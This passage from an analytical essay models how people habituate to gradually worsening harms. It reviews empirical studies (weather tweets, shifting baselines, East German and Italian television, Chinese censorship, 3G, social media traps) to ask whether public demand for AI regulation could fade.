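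Use also does not always shift preferences in a product's favour. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that stops its user from acting selfishly. This makes cooperation credible, but selfish people profit from it more than cooperative people do, so the cooperative share of the population shrinks and eventually nobody adopts the AI. The half-point a year in the example above therefore assumes that people enjoy a product more as they use it, which needs evidence for each product.

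### Harm that compounds

Many worries about AI concern growth that feeds on itself. Suppose that harm starts at H0 and grows by a constant percentage, H = H0e^(gt), and that people begin fully used to the starting level. Then:

G = (g/(g+λ))H0(e^(gt) − e^(−λt))

The second exponential soon dies away, after which the felt gap is a fixed share, g/(g+λ), of the harm. Because the harm grows without limit, the gap does too, so public demand always comes eventually.

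But demand comes late. If H0 = 1 and harm grows 10% a year, people feel a third of the harm. The gap passes 10, and demand begins, only when harm reaches 30 in year 34. Lock-in follows in year 46, so almost three-quarters of the time to lock-in passes before anyone complains. At 5% a year, people feel a fifth of the harm, and demand begins in year 78, 14 years before lock-in. Below about 2.2% a year, lock-in comes first and demand can no longer correct anything, so there is again a critical growth rate.

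Compounding harm is therefore less hopeless than a slow, steady harm but more dangerous than a moderately fast one. Its early record is also misleading. In the 10% case, an observer would see three decades of growing harm and public quiet, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the public had adapted for good.

### What would break the model

The model's most pessimistic results assume that people react only to change. If they also care a little about how bad things are, their discontent becomes G + wH, where w is the weight on the level of harm. With w = 0.1, harm growing by 2 a year, which previously drew no protest, provokes demand in about year 9, more than 40 years before lock-in. The critical rate disappears once w reaches θ/K, which is 0.1 here, and at that weight the rising threshold no longer extinguishes demand either. So the pessimistic results hold only if people give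 the level of harm less than a tenth of the weight they give the felt gap.

There is some evidence that the level of harm matters. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, showed 4,234 Americans a fictional governor who shared their party and policies, and asked at each step whether they would vote to remove the governor. Respondents took longer to choose removal when the governor's offences against democracy grew steadily worse than when the same offences came in the opposite order, as the model predicts. But most of them eventually chose removal, which suggests that the offences added up. A survey can't test habituation properly, though, because respondents don't have years to get used to the governor.

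Caring about the level of harm doesn't always protect people. In Grillo and Prato's *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, citizens judge a politician both by results and by how far those results beat or miss expectations. A politician who attacks democratic norms lowers expectations and can then gain support by retreating partway, because people are relieved that it wasn't worse. The same thing can happen in the habituation model. If harm falls from 60 to 50 after people have got used to 60, the felt gap is minus 10, and they feel grateful even though conditions are still halfway to lock-in.

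Sudden incidents also interrupt smooth growth. If a harm grows by only 1 a year, the gap settles at 5. A scandal that raises the harm by 8 overnight then widens the gap to 13, and demand appears at once. But the baseline catches up and the demand disappears in a little over two years, so officials have to act within that time.

People must also connect an incident to the right cause. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey of 1,605 people in which those who had experienced more record-hot days rated the year's daytime heat as worse than in the past. The effect was small, under a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for ten extra record days, and the record days made no significant difference to belief in climate change. Similarly, people might be furious when an AI system fails and ask for that system to be fixed, while the slower change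 that caused the failure continues.

Written records can keep the baseline from shifting. Someone who compares today with a record from year zero feels the whole harm, so a rise of 2 a year reaches the threshold in year 5. It helps if the record is easy to read. *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports an experiment in which more than 700 people saw the history of a fictional town, plotted either as winter temperatures or as whether the lake froze each year. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. A second experiment, with about 400 people, suggested that this happens because a yes-or-no record makes a gradual trend look like a sudden shift. A council that hands its work to AI could keep such a record by publishing each year whether its staff could still set a budget without the system.

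Finally, the model assumes that everyone adjusts at the same rate, but real people differ. Suppose that most people adjust at λ = 0.2 but one in five adjusts at 0.05, perhaps because they are older or keep better records. When harm grows by 2 a year, the slow adjusters start to object in about year 6, and their felt gap approaches 40 while everyone else's levels off at 10. Most people never object, yet a fifth of the population grows increasingly angry. Newcomers lower the average felt gap, since they take the current level of harm as their baseline and so start with a gap of zero.

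A much fuller model of climate policy includes habituation alongside other influences. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) divides the public into supporters, opponents and neutrals, who influence each other and affect policy through their opinions. When people in the model judge the weather against a fixed baseline, everyone eventually supports climate policy. When they compare it with the past eight years, it sometimes seems unusually cold, and opponents who readily accept evidence for their own side can hold out. Even so, only just over 5% of 100,000 runs fell into the groups with delays of several decades, and those runs tended to combine weak social influence and unresponsive politics with biases like the shifting baseline.

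That result is more encouraging than the table above, but it concerns an issue that already had organised supporters and decades of temperature records when the simulated years began. It also relies on limited data. Moore (2022) writes in *How to model society's response to climate change* that the long-term data on opinion, policy and behaviour needed to calibrate such a model don't exist.

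## Observational studies of how people get used to worsening conditions

Researchers can use shorter records to test the prediction that attention to a slow harm fades while the harm persists. Temperature suits this test well because weather stations keep recording it whether or not people care, and social media posts show how often people mention it.

### Unusual weather on Twitter

The adjustment speed in the model above is based on Moore and colleagues' two-to-eight-year baseline. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts that 12.8 million people sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a post as about the weather if it contained a word from a list of weather terms, and checked this method by hand on 6,000 posts. To measure how remarkable a week's weather was, they counted the weather posts in each county and adjusted for how many people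 there used Twitter. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990, the first decade in their temperature records, and allowed for rain, cloud and humidity.

The posts covered less than three years, too short a period to watch people get used to a changing climate, so the researchers compared places instead. Since the 1980s, temperatures had risen a lot in some counties and seasons but had hardly changed or had fallen in others. If people judge weather by recent experience, the same unusual week should cause more talk where such weeks are new than where people have had them for years.

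In cold weather, a week 3°C below the 1980s average led people to mention the weather more than usual where such weeks were new, but not where they had occurred for more than five years in a row. The weather of two to four years earlier had the most influence on what people treated as normal. People seemed to get used to hot, humid weeks even faster, but that estimate is less precise, and it became much more uncertain when the researchers included dry heat. The firmest evidence therefore comes from cold weather, which makes it slightly less suited to drawing conclusions about warming.

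The researchers also tested whether people had stopped posting about unusual weather because they no longer suffered from it, perhaps after buying better coats and air conditioners. They used two standard programs to score the words in posts that didn't mention the weather as positive or negative. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts more negative, and still did so after five to ten years of such weather, long after people had stopped remarking on it. Frances Moore of UC Davis said in a university press release that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it."

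This difference between what people say and how they feel matters because officials and companies often learn about a harm by counting complaints. If people complain only about what surprises them, the count will fall as the surprise wears off, and officials and companies will record an improvement that never happened. The police forces in Christiano's scenario eventually have to suppress complaints to bring the numbers down, but posts on Twitter declined without any suppression.

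In the model's terms, people's talk followed the felt gap, while their mood followed the level of harm. This split is also a problem for the stronger versions of the argument about adapted preferences. These people had not come to like the weather, and nothing suggests that they had stopped preferring milder temperatures. Their baseline had shifted but their preferences had not adapted, so a clear comparison with the past might bring the complaints back.

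Other studies have also found that heat keeps affecting people's mood. In *Variable and dynamic associations between hot weather, thermal comfort*, people surveyed repeatedly over one summer came to find the same temperatures cooler and more comfortable, but the link between heat and their emotional state didn't change. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* analysed 8.2 billion tweets from 190 countries and found that heatwaves had an increasingly negative effect on the mood of posts over eight years. If people had been adapting, the harm per heatwave should have shrunk, unless the heatwaves were getting worse.

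*The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) reports that extreme heat in 2023 worsened online mood by 53% more than the average for 2006–2022. This figure is more striking, but it is weaker evidence on whether people get used to worsening conditions. The researchers first estimated how mood responds to heat and then applied that estimate to the temperatures people actually had, so a hotter year gives a bigger number even if people are getting used to the heat.

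Moore and colleagues also combined their shifting baseline with climate projections for a future with high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter over this century compared with 1981–2010, but compared with what people would by then consider normal, years are on average only slightly warmer than expected, and about a quarter seem cooler. This assumes that people keep adjusting at the same speed in temperatures hotter than any in the data, and the researchers warn that they may not.

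They also warn that their results apply only to average temperatures, because people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires. *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (2023) supports this distinction. In places hit by a hurricane, tweets about climate change rose by about 80% within three weeks and were still 40% higher after three months. This temporary rise is much like the scandal in the model, which creates a demand that officials have to use before it fades.

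Moore and colleagues call the link between remarking on temperatures and supporting climate policy "not straightforward". In a rough check, they found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual recent temperatures were relative to the shifting baseline, even after allowing for total warming since the 1980s. But people have other ways of knowing about a trend. The researcher Peter Howe said in Grist's *Your weather tweets are showing your climate amnesia* that in his surveys, people in 89 countries could tell when overall temperatures were rising. He added that people's existing beliefs, which politics helps to form, shape what they think they have experienced.

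### Forgetting and never having known

Most earlier research on shifted baselines concerns a slower process, in which people who never saw the earlier conditions replace those who remember them. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly introduced the term in 1995 to describe a habit in his profession. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural level and measured losses from there, so nobody added up the whole decline.

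*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how older and younger people see the same environment. Participants described, for example, how plentiful fish used to be or whether the rains had changed. In 55 of the 77 comparisons in these studies, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they described a better past or saw more decline. Younger people had the higher baseline in nine, and 13 were unclear. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 clear comparisons) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

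The size of the difference varied widely. Among fishers in Italy, the youngest generation thought over 80% fewer seabed species were depleted than the oldest did. In other places, old and young hardly differed. Soga and Gaston couldn't calculate an average because the studies used such different methods, so they counted only the direction of each result, which gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one.

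About 80% of the comparisons come from people such as fishers and farmers, who depend on the environment for a living and have good reason to notice its decline. Yet the younger ones still report less of it. Every study in the review questioned people at a single time, so the age difference could have other explanations. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, since nearly all of the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. Fisheries researchers who looked for an age difference and didn't find one may not have published. Some of the studies also asked people how much change they had noticed, and a fisher of 25 may accurately report less decline than one of 70 because of a shorter career.

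Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, distinguish personal amnesia from generational amnesia. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the earlier conditions now believe that things were always roughly as they are. In generational amnesia, people judge only by their own experience, and older people don't pass theirs on. The Twitter users fit neither description exactly, since many of them might have remembered the old winters well if asked, even though they had stopped finding the new ones worth mentioning.

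The two kinds of amnesia call for different remedies. An old photograph or a neighbour can remind someone who has forgotten, but someone who never knew has to trust a record that other people kept. Soga and Gaston think that restoring a place, even a small one, is the most direct remedy because it lets people see for themselves what is possible. They note that information alone often has limited and short-lived effects.

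Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people about their memories of Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in China, and compared the answers with official records. The number of fish species in the local river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020 after the authorities cleaned up the water and restocked it. Most respondents correctly judged how fish, water quality and green space had changed. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because people tended to say that everything had improved, which was correct for anyone who arrived after 2009.

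Age didn't predict how much people knew about the district's earlier condition, but the number of years they had known the district did. A retired person who moved there last year would have a newcomer's baseline, so a community can lose knowledge of its past when people move as well as when they die. Respondents who got their information from state-run television knew less about the earlier condition.

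These findings partly support Davidson's hope that people who live through the arrival of AI will remember how things used to be, since people with longer experience of a place tended to know it better. But the Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual weather within about five years, without any change of generation, so people can remember an earlier condition and still stop finding its loss worth mentioning.

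### Harms that come with a benefit

The weather studies can't show what happens when a harm comes from something people buy and enjoy, because weather isn't a product and hardly anyone would miss a heatwave. Cars are a better comparison because they pollute the air everyone breathes, but their owners would hate to give them up.

Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, tested whether people judge cars by a special standard. They randomly assigned 2,157 UK adults to rate either statements about driving or matching statements about something else. Of those asked about smoking, 75% agreed that people shouldn't smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17% of those asked about driving agreed that people shouldn't drive there. The researchers call this bias "motonormativity". According to Edinburgh Napier University's *Essential Evidence 4 Scotland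 No 89 Motonormativity* (2024), they attribute it to lifelong influences, from watching parents drive to media messages that short car trips are normal and desirable.

The gap is large, but it may not all be bias. Someone could think that exhaust fumes are as bad as smoke and still reasonably tolerate them, because cities need deliveries and ambulances but don't need cigarettes. Khader warns observers not to mistake this kind of trade-off for a warped desire. The experiment also questioned people only once, so it can't show that they used to object to traffic fumes and then got used to them. The answers about smoking show that people can also lose their tolerance of a harm, even when it comes from a product that millions of them enjoyed. Britons put up with smoke in pubs, offices and trains for generations, and most now object to it even outdoors.

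In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) repeated the comparison with 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the UK and the US, this time showing everyone both versions. On a seven-point scale, people agreed with the statement about smoking 2.15 points more than with the one about driving. The gap was smallest in the Netherlands (1.77) and largest in the US (2.42), which fits the idea that a country's streets and habits affect what its people will tolerate.

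The results for the other four pairs of statements were much weaker. People judged loud cars only slightly more leniently than loud music, and drivers only slightly more leniently than people operating dangerous machinery. The remaining two pairs showed the opposite pattern, with respondents less likely to call traffic deaths unavoidable than deaths from disease, and more willing to subsidise cyclists than drivers. The five pairs barely correlated, so they may not measure a single bias. The result for fumes is solid, but the broader claim that people judge everything about cars differently needs better evidence.

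The earlier studies found a similar bias in people who didn't rely on cars, and in the 2025 study, how people travelled didn't help to predict it. If the bias were an acquired want, it would be strongest in people who drive. The tolerance seems instead to come from living in a society arranged around cars, whether or not one drives. If AI products worked the same way, people who never used them might also stop objecting to their harms.

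Walker and te Brömmelstroet also found that people thought they were unusual in wanting alternatives to the car. Of the US respondents, 66% believed they supported travel without cars more than other local people did, and only 8% believed they supported it less. Most people can't be more supportive than their neighbours, so many respondents must have underestimated their neighbours' support or overstated their own. If they underestimated it, some of the people who stay quiet about cars want change but think they are alone. Their silence is closer to resignation or preference falsification than to contentment, and it might end if they learned what others think. The researchers recruited participants online and don't claim that the samples represent each country, but they cite a nationally representative UK survey that found a similar underestimate of support for cycling.

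### The same trend as a yes-or-no record

If people stop noticing because each year looks much like the last, how the record is presented should affect what they see. The lake-freezing experiments described in *Informing the Boiling Frog* show this. Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues published the full results in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Across experiments with 799 people, participants rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher when they saw the lake record than when they saw winter temperatures, a modest but reliable difference.

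SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports average ratings for the fictional town of 7.5 out of 10 with the lake record and 6.6 with the temperatures. For real lakes in the northern hemisphere, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. In a further experiment, 73% of those who saw the lake record thought the data contained a sudden change, against 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw the lake record also thought the town's temperature had risen more, though they had seen no temperatures.

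These experiments show that ordinary people can recognise a slow trend from a good record, but they have two limits. The sudden change people saw was an illusion, so a campaigner who uses such charts gains attention partly because viewers misread accurate data. The second limit is that participants rated the impact on a town minutes after seeing a chart, and none of them had to give anything up. The researchers leave the question of whether such charts lead to action to future work.

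### Worry about climate change rose anyway

Americans became more worried about global warming over most of the period from late 2008 to 2026, although worry should have faded as the planet warmed if getting used to the weather controlled what people think about climate change. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that half of Americans were at least somewhat worried at the start of 2010, down from 63% in late 2008 (*American opinion cools on global warming*, 2010). By November 2016, when Moore and colleagues' Twitter data end, six in ten were worried, the most in eight years (Diehm, 2017, *Worries about global warming at highest level since November 2008*). The figure was 66% in April 2026 (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026, *Climate Change in the American Mind*).

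Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* shows a similar pattern for more intense worry. The share of Americans who worry "a great deal" fell to a low of 25% in 2011, reached 45% in 2017 and was 44% in March 2026. The drop between 2008 and 2010 shows that worry can also fall for reasons unrelated to habituation, since 13 points in little over a year is much too fast for people to have got used to a warmer climate.

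The rise came from Democrats and independents. Gallup found that the share worrying a great deal rose from 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% in the years since among Democrats, and from 29% to 45% among independents, but fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans, with a low of 6% in 2026. Democrats and Republicans live through much the same warming, so politics explains the opposite shifts in their opinions better than experience of the weather does. Gallup also suggests that worry has stayed high because the Trump administration has reversed earlier climate policies, which is what Wlezien's thermostat model predicts when the public gets less of a policy than it wants.

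Young people also do not demand less action on climate change, although their lower baselines might be expected to have that effect. In a Pew survey from March 2026, reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), nearly half of right-leaning Americans under 30 said that the US was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50. People who never experienced the older climate can still learn about it from thermometer records, schools and campaigners, and compare it with the present.

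The prediction that attention fades holds for everyday talk about the weather but not for worry about climate change. This counts against any version of the argument in which getting used to a harm is enough to remove public concern. It counts less against a version limited to harms without good records, because climate change had decades of measurements and organised groups to publicise them.

Americans have recently talked less about climate change, though their worry has not declined. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that only 31% of Americans discuss global warming with family and friends even occasionally. The share who hear about it in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in the early 2020s to 39%, and the share who hear people they know mention it that often fell from 25% to 17%. Pollsters still detect the worry because they ask about it every year. If nobody measured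 or asked about a harm from AI, people would have to raise it themselves, and fewer people now do that even for climate change.

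## Natural and field experiments on entertainment, information and political demand

To test whether giving people something gratifying lowers their political demand, researchers need two similar groups, only one of which receives it. Sometimes the groups form by accident, as when a hill blocks a television signal, and sometimes researchers assign people to them by lottery.

### West German television in East Germany

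During the Cold War, Western governments broadcast into communist countries in the hope that accurate news and glimpses of richer lives would turn people against their rulers. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested whether this worked in East Germany. Most East Germans could pick up West German television, but hills and distance cut off much of the Dresden district in the south-east.

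Kern and Hainmueller used a formerly classified survey that an East German youth research institute ran between November 1988 and February 1989. It covered 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults, who filled in unmarked questionnaires and put them in a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

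People who watched and people who didn't gave almost the same answers about the government. But discontented people may have made more effort to watch, which would hide any calming effect. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places instead of viewers, dividing the difference in political answers between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in the share of people who watched. For example, gaps of 0.14 points in support and 0.66 in viewing would imply an effect of about 0.2 points on each person whose viewing depended on reception.

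Watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of the communist government, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Viewers agreed more strongly that they felt closely attached to East Germany, that officials used power in ways that matched their own views, and that Marxism-Leninism was right.

The method works only if Dresden was otherwise like the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual in Dresden's votes in the 1946 state elections, before television arrived, or in its living conditions in 1988. East Germans rarely moved house, so few could have left Dresden for better reception. A 1984 survey gave similar results, including when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had little reception.

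Applications to emigrate are a harder test, because applicants risked their jobs and even prosecution. In 1988 people in the Dresden district filed 16.4 applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the district, counties without reception averaged 6.0 applications a year per 1,000 residents in 1985–88, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. This comparison rests on only 16 counties, but it avoids the objection that Dresden as a whole was unusual.

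Kern and Hainmueller think the main reason was that Western television offered an escape. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and viewers rated their satisfaction with their leisure about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. Western news about crime and unemployment may also have put viewers off capitalism, but the evidence for this is weaker.

People whose evenings improve have good reason to be happier, and they may still want the same things from their government. In Wlezien's thermostat model, their conditions have moved closer to their preferences, which needn't have changed. But better evenings are no reason to think better of Marxism-Leninism, so the rise in agreement with it suggests that contentment with one part of life also made people judge the government less harshly.

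East German officials eventually noticed that Western television seemed to make people more content. In the 1960s, party youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west. By the late 1980s, local officials in the town of Weissenberg were pleading with the state to let residents keep an illegal satellite dish, saying residents were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials had reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep the dish. In Marienberg, an order to remove a dish that served 4,000 households set off massive protests. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top committee, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

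The people of Marienberg took political action to defend an acquired want, and an authoritarian government gave way. So a product can make people calmer about the system they live under while also making it politically very difficult for officials to take the product away.

The survey covered only young people. The effect was too small to save the government, and the Berlin Wall fell less than a year after the last questionnaires came in.

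### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

Italy offers a test in a democracy, where voters can influence what is broadcast. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a private television network, later called Mediaset, by taking over local stations. The state broadcaster showed mostly news and educational programmes, while Mediaset showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and had no news programmes until 1991. About half of Italians could get a good signal in 1985, and nearly all by 1990.

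Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places that received Berlusconi's channels early with places that received them a few years later. Berlusconi had mostly inherited the transmitters and had no plans to enter politics until 1992–93, so he is unlikely to have placed them to win votes. To rule out other differences, they calculated each town's actual signal and the signal it would have had on flat ground, then compared towns in the same small area whose signals differed because of terrain. Signal strength in 1985 was not reliably linked to how these towns voted between 1976 and 1992.

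When Berlusconi's new party, Forza Italia, first ran in 1994, it did better where the channels had arrived early. In a 2017 working paper, Durante and colleagues estimate the gain at 0.85 percentage points for each standard deviation of signal strength. The gain was similar in every election until 2008. It disappeared in 2013, but the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian, won about half a point more in the same towns. A shift in ideology is an unlikely explanation, because the movement leaned left and Forza Italia leaned right.

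Using surveys of individual voters, Durante and colleagues found that the effect came from the youngest and oldest viewers, who watched the most television, and found no reliable effect on the ages in between. People under 10 in 1985 were later 7.8 percentage points more likely to vote for Forza Italia where the signal was a standard deviation stronger, and people aged 55 or over were 9.8 points more likely.

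The older viewers stayed loyal to the channels, and when Mediaset added news programmes with a strong bias towards Berlusconi, they were 16.6 percentage points more likely to get their news there. The children, once adults, were about 13 points less likely to say that politics interested them and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association, a category that included parties and unions. They also did worse in tests of numeracy and literacy.

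The children's loss of interest fits the prediction that gratification lowers political demand, but turnout doesn't. In all six elections from 1994 to 2013, turnout was slightly higher in towns with early access, though the difference was reliable only in 2013. People who had grown up with more entertainment voted as often as others, but differently.

Berlusconi ran in 1994 partly because he feared a victory by the left, which had criticised Mediaset's dominance and wanted to reform the media industry. Durante and colleagues estimate that, without entertainment television, his coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 district seats that the two main coalitions contested. Viewers' votes could therefore make media reform less likely even if the viewers didn't oppose it or think about it.

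These estimates have weaknesses. Towns with a stronger signal were still slightly richer and better educated after the researchers controlled for geography, so they also had to adjust for income and schooling. The voter surveys recorded where people lived when they answered, and some will have moved since 1985. The children's test-score results are imprecise. The effect on votes is the best-supported finding, partly because it holds up when the researchers compare only neighbouring towns.

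### Chinese students and the uncensored internet

East Germans and Italians became more content or less engaged after they received something new. Beijing students had a different kind of low demand, in that most didn't bother to read uncensored foreign news even though they could have done so for a modest price. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran a field experiment to find out why.

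Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two universities and set aside the 331 who already used software to get round China's internet censorship. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to such software, starting in December 2015. The software was fast, took less than a minute to set up, and normally cost $25 a month. In their 2018 draft, they report that only 55% of the students who got free access and nothing else activated it. In the same period, 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week.

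Those who did use the software for uncensored access spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and this didn't change over the following months.

Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read blocked news sites. Two months of newsletters describing the sites had little effect. Over the next two months, they sent four short quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times*. Students started reading the site and kept reading after the payments stopped. They read more in weeks with more censored news, such as when journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore companies. When the free access ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

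Their trust in the central government was also 1.58 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than that of students who hadn't read foreign news. They were more likely to say that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to study abroad, up from about 21%, but no more likely to say they had joined protests or voted in local elections.

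Chen and Yang's experiment is the clearest experimental evidence of an adapted preference in the sense used here. The students' low interest in foreign news suited a censored internet, and similar students wanted more of it under other conditions. The experiment is also the clearest evidence that such a preference can be reversed cheaply, in this case with newsletters and $10 in prizes. Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the students' earlier lack of interest, because such small sums wouldn't have overcome fear. They think the students had underestimated how much they would learn.

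The new demand may also be an acquired want, since Chen and Yang can't fully separate learning that the news was valuable from getting into the habit of reading it. The students' new beliefs weren't always more accurate, as the students became more pessimistic about the Chinese stock market than its later performance justified. So the experiment can show that the earlier preference depended on censorship, but not that the later one is the students' true preference.

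The other complication is that the students with free access alone got a large new supply of entertainment, yet Chen and Yang pool them with the students who had no access when comparing political attitudes. This suggests that the entertainment didn't make them noticeably more content with the government. East Germans were short of things to do in the evening, while Beijing students already had Chinese video sites. If the calming effect depends on how much new entertainment adds to what people already have, it should be weaker in societies with plenty of entertainment, unless the new product meets an unmet need.

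The experiment also shows that a few informed people have difficulty informing everyone else. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was about 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang simulated giving every student free access without encouragement, and the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers rose by only 3 percentage points. When they added encouragement for everyone, the share reached 98%.

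The participants were elite students in their late teens and twenties. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though they resembled those who stayed. A national programme might have provoked a crackdown.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The widest study points in the opposite direction to the East German result. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for everyday web browsing, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of governments fell as mobile internet access grew.

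3G brought games, videos and gossip as well as news, but its effect on government approval depended on what people could learn. Approval fell only where the state didn't censor the internet, and it fell further where the state censored newspapers and television, leaving the internet as the main source of unwelcome news. If anything gratifying calmed people, approval should have risen instead. After the Panama Papers and other corruption scandals, people in regions with 3G thought their governments more corrupt. Guriev and colleagues also found that in the few countries with the least corruption, 3G made people think better of their governments.

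That last result matters for the argument about adapted preferences because it shows that discontent can fall without habituation. People who learn that their officials are fairly honest have a good reason to complain less. To interpret a fall in support for AI regulation, researchers would need to know whether the public had got used to a harm or had correctly learned that it was smaller than feared.

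Lower approval also isn't the same as an effective demand for correction. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread, but among opposition parties only anti-establishment populists gained. This resembles Christiano's expectation that populist movements will push hard for reform but target it badly. The survey data end in 2017, before short-video feeds and AI chatbots became common, so they describe an earlier and probably less absorbing mobile internet.

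### Users who would rather a product did not exist

These studies all look at how the supply of entertainment or information changes people's view of their government. People may also keep using a product while wanting a rule against it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility in experiments with US college students, which involved TikTok, Instagram and real payments.

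Economists often value a free product by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give it up. This assumes that everyone else keeps using it. But a student who quits Instagram while others stay may miss invitations and jokes, so part of the payment compensates for being left out, a harm the product itself creates. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore also measured how students valued giving up the platform when others did too.

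In a made-up example, Ana would want $50 to leave a social platform for a month while her friends stayed, but would pay $20 for all of them, herself included, to leave together. By the usual measure, the platform is worth $50 a month to her, but she would be $20 better off if it didn't exist, even if she opens it every day.

Many real students were in Ana's position. The platforms benefited them by the usual measure, but the benefit became a loss once the researchers included the effects on non-users. In the working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that large shares of *active* users would prefer each platform not to exist, which they call a product market trap.

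Such a person doesn't have an adapted preference about the rule, even if they are a heavy user. The model's assumption that use raises the threshold for public demand is wrong for people like Ana, who already believe a ban would help and need only a guarantee that it would apply to everyone. One test would be whether heavy users support general rules such as minimum ages for social media accounts.

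The experiment is a limited guide to how people would vote. All the participants were college students. A national ban would also raise questions about free speech, enforcement and trust in the government, so some people who would enjoy a month without TikTok would still vote against it.

### What decides the direction

The effect of media depends a good deal on whether it distracts or informs people, which depends on how they use it as well as what it contains. West German channels carried serious reporting about East Germany, but viewers used them mainly to relax. The software in Beijing gave students access to the world's news, but they used it for Google and YouTube until someone gave them a reason to look at a newspaper. A small nudge can therefore change how people use the media available to them.

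It also matters whether the product itself causes the harm. West German television didn't cause East Germany's shortages or travel ban, so viewers could enjoy it without blaming it for them. Social media users bear some of the harm that social media causes, and many of them noticed.

| Study | How people mostly used the supply | Did the supply cause the harm? | What happened to political demand |
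|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and Hainmueller | Entertainment | No | Lower: more support for the government, fewer applications to leave |
| Durante and colleagues | Entertainment | Partly, through its owner's political power | Mixed: less interest among those who watched as children, but no fall in turnout |
| Chen and Yang | Entertainment and search; news only after encouragement | No | Little change with access alone, higher after encouragement |
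| Guriev and colleagues | Mixed, including news of corruption | Mostly no | Higher where the state didn't censor, except in the least corrupt countries |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Entertainment and contact with friends | Yes | Many users wanted the product gone |

People can use something and still support a rule against it when each person's use makes life worse for others. In Marienberg, watching television did not harm the neighbours, so residents who liked the dish also wanted it to stay. Someone who quits social media while others stay is worse off, so a person can like having an account and still want the platform gone.

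AI products fall on both sides of this line. A student who thinks that classmates write their essays with AI may feel forced to do the same, and so may a worker whose colleagues now finish reports in half the time. These users resemble Ana, and we can infer little from their heavy use about how they would vote. An AI companion is more like the satellite dish. A person who gives one up while others keep theirs doesn't fall behind, so someone who loves a companion will probably oppose a rule against it. On this reasoning, acquired wants should weaken demand for regulating companions more than demand for regulating AI at work or school. None of the five studies tested an AI product, so this is an extrapolation from how the products work.

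### From broadcasts to AI systems that respond to each user

Unlike a television channel, which sends everyone the same programme, an AI system can explain a council's budget to one user and play a romantic partner for another, so researchers can't classify it in advance as distracting or informative. The Beijing result suggests that the ability to inform will have little effect by itself. Citizens who could ask a chatbot whether their government is losing control of AI may never think to ask. A developer could design the system to raise such matters unprompted, much as Chen and Yang did with their quizzes, but a company that depends on keeping users happy has little reason to do so.

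An AI system can also adjust to the person using it. Mediaset kept older viewers for years with programmes it made for everyone, and its later news programmes influenced them. A system that learns what each user enjoys might create a stronger attachment, or it might lose users' trust once they realise what it is doing. The media studies can't show which is more likely, because none of them varied how closely the content fitted each person. Finding out requires experiments with AI chatbots.

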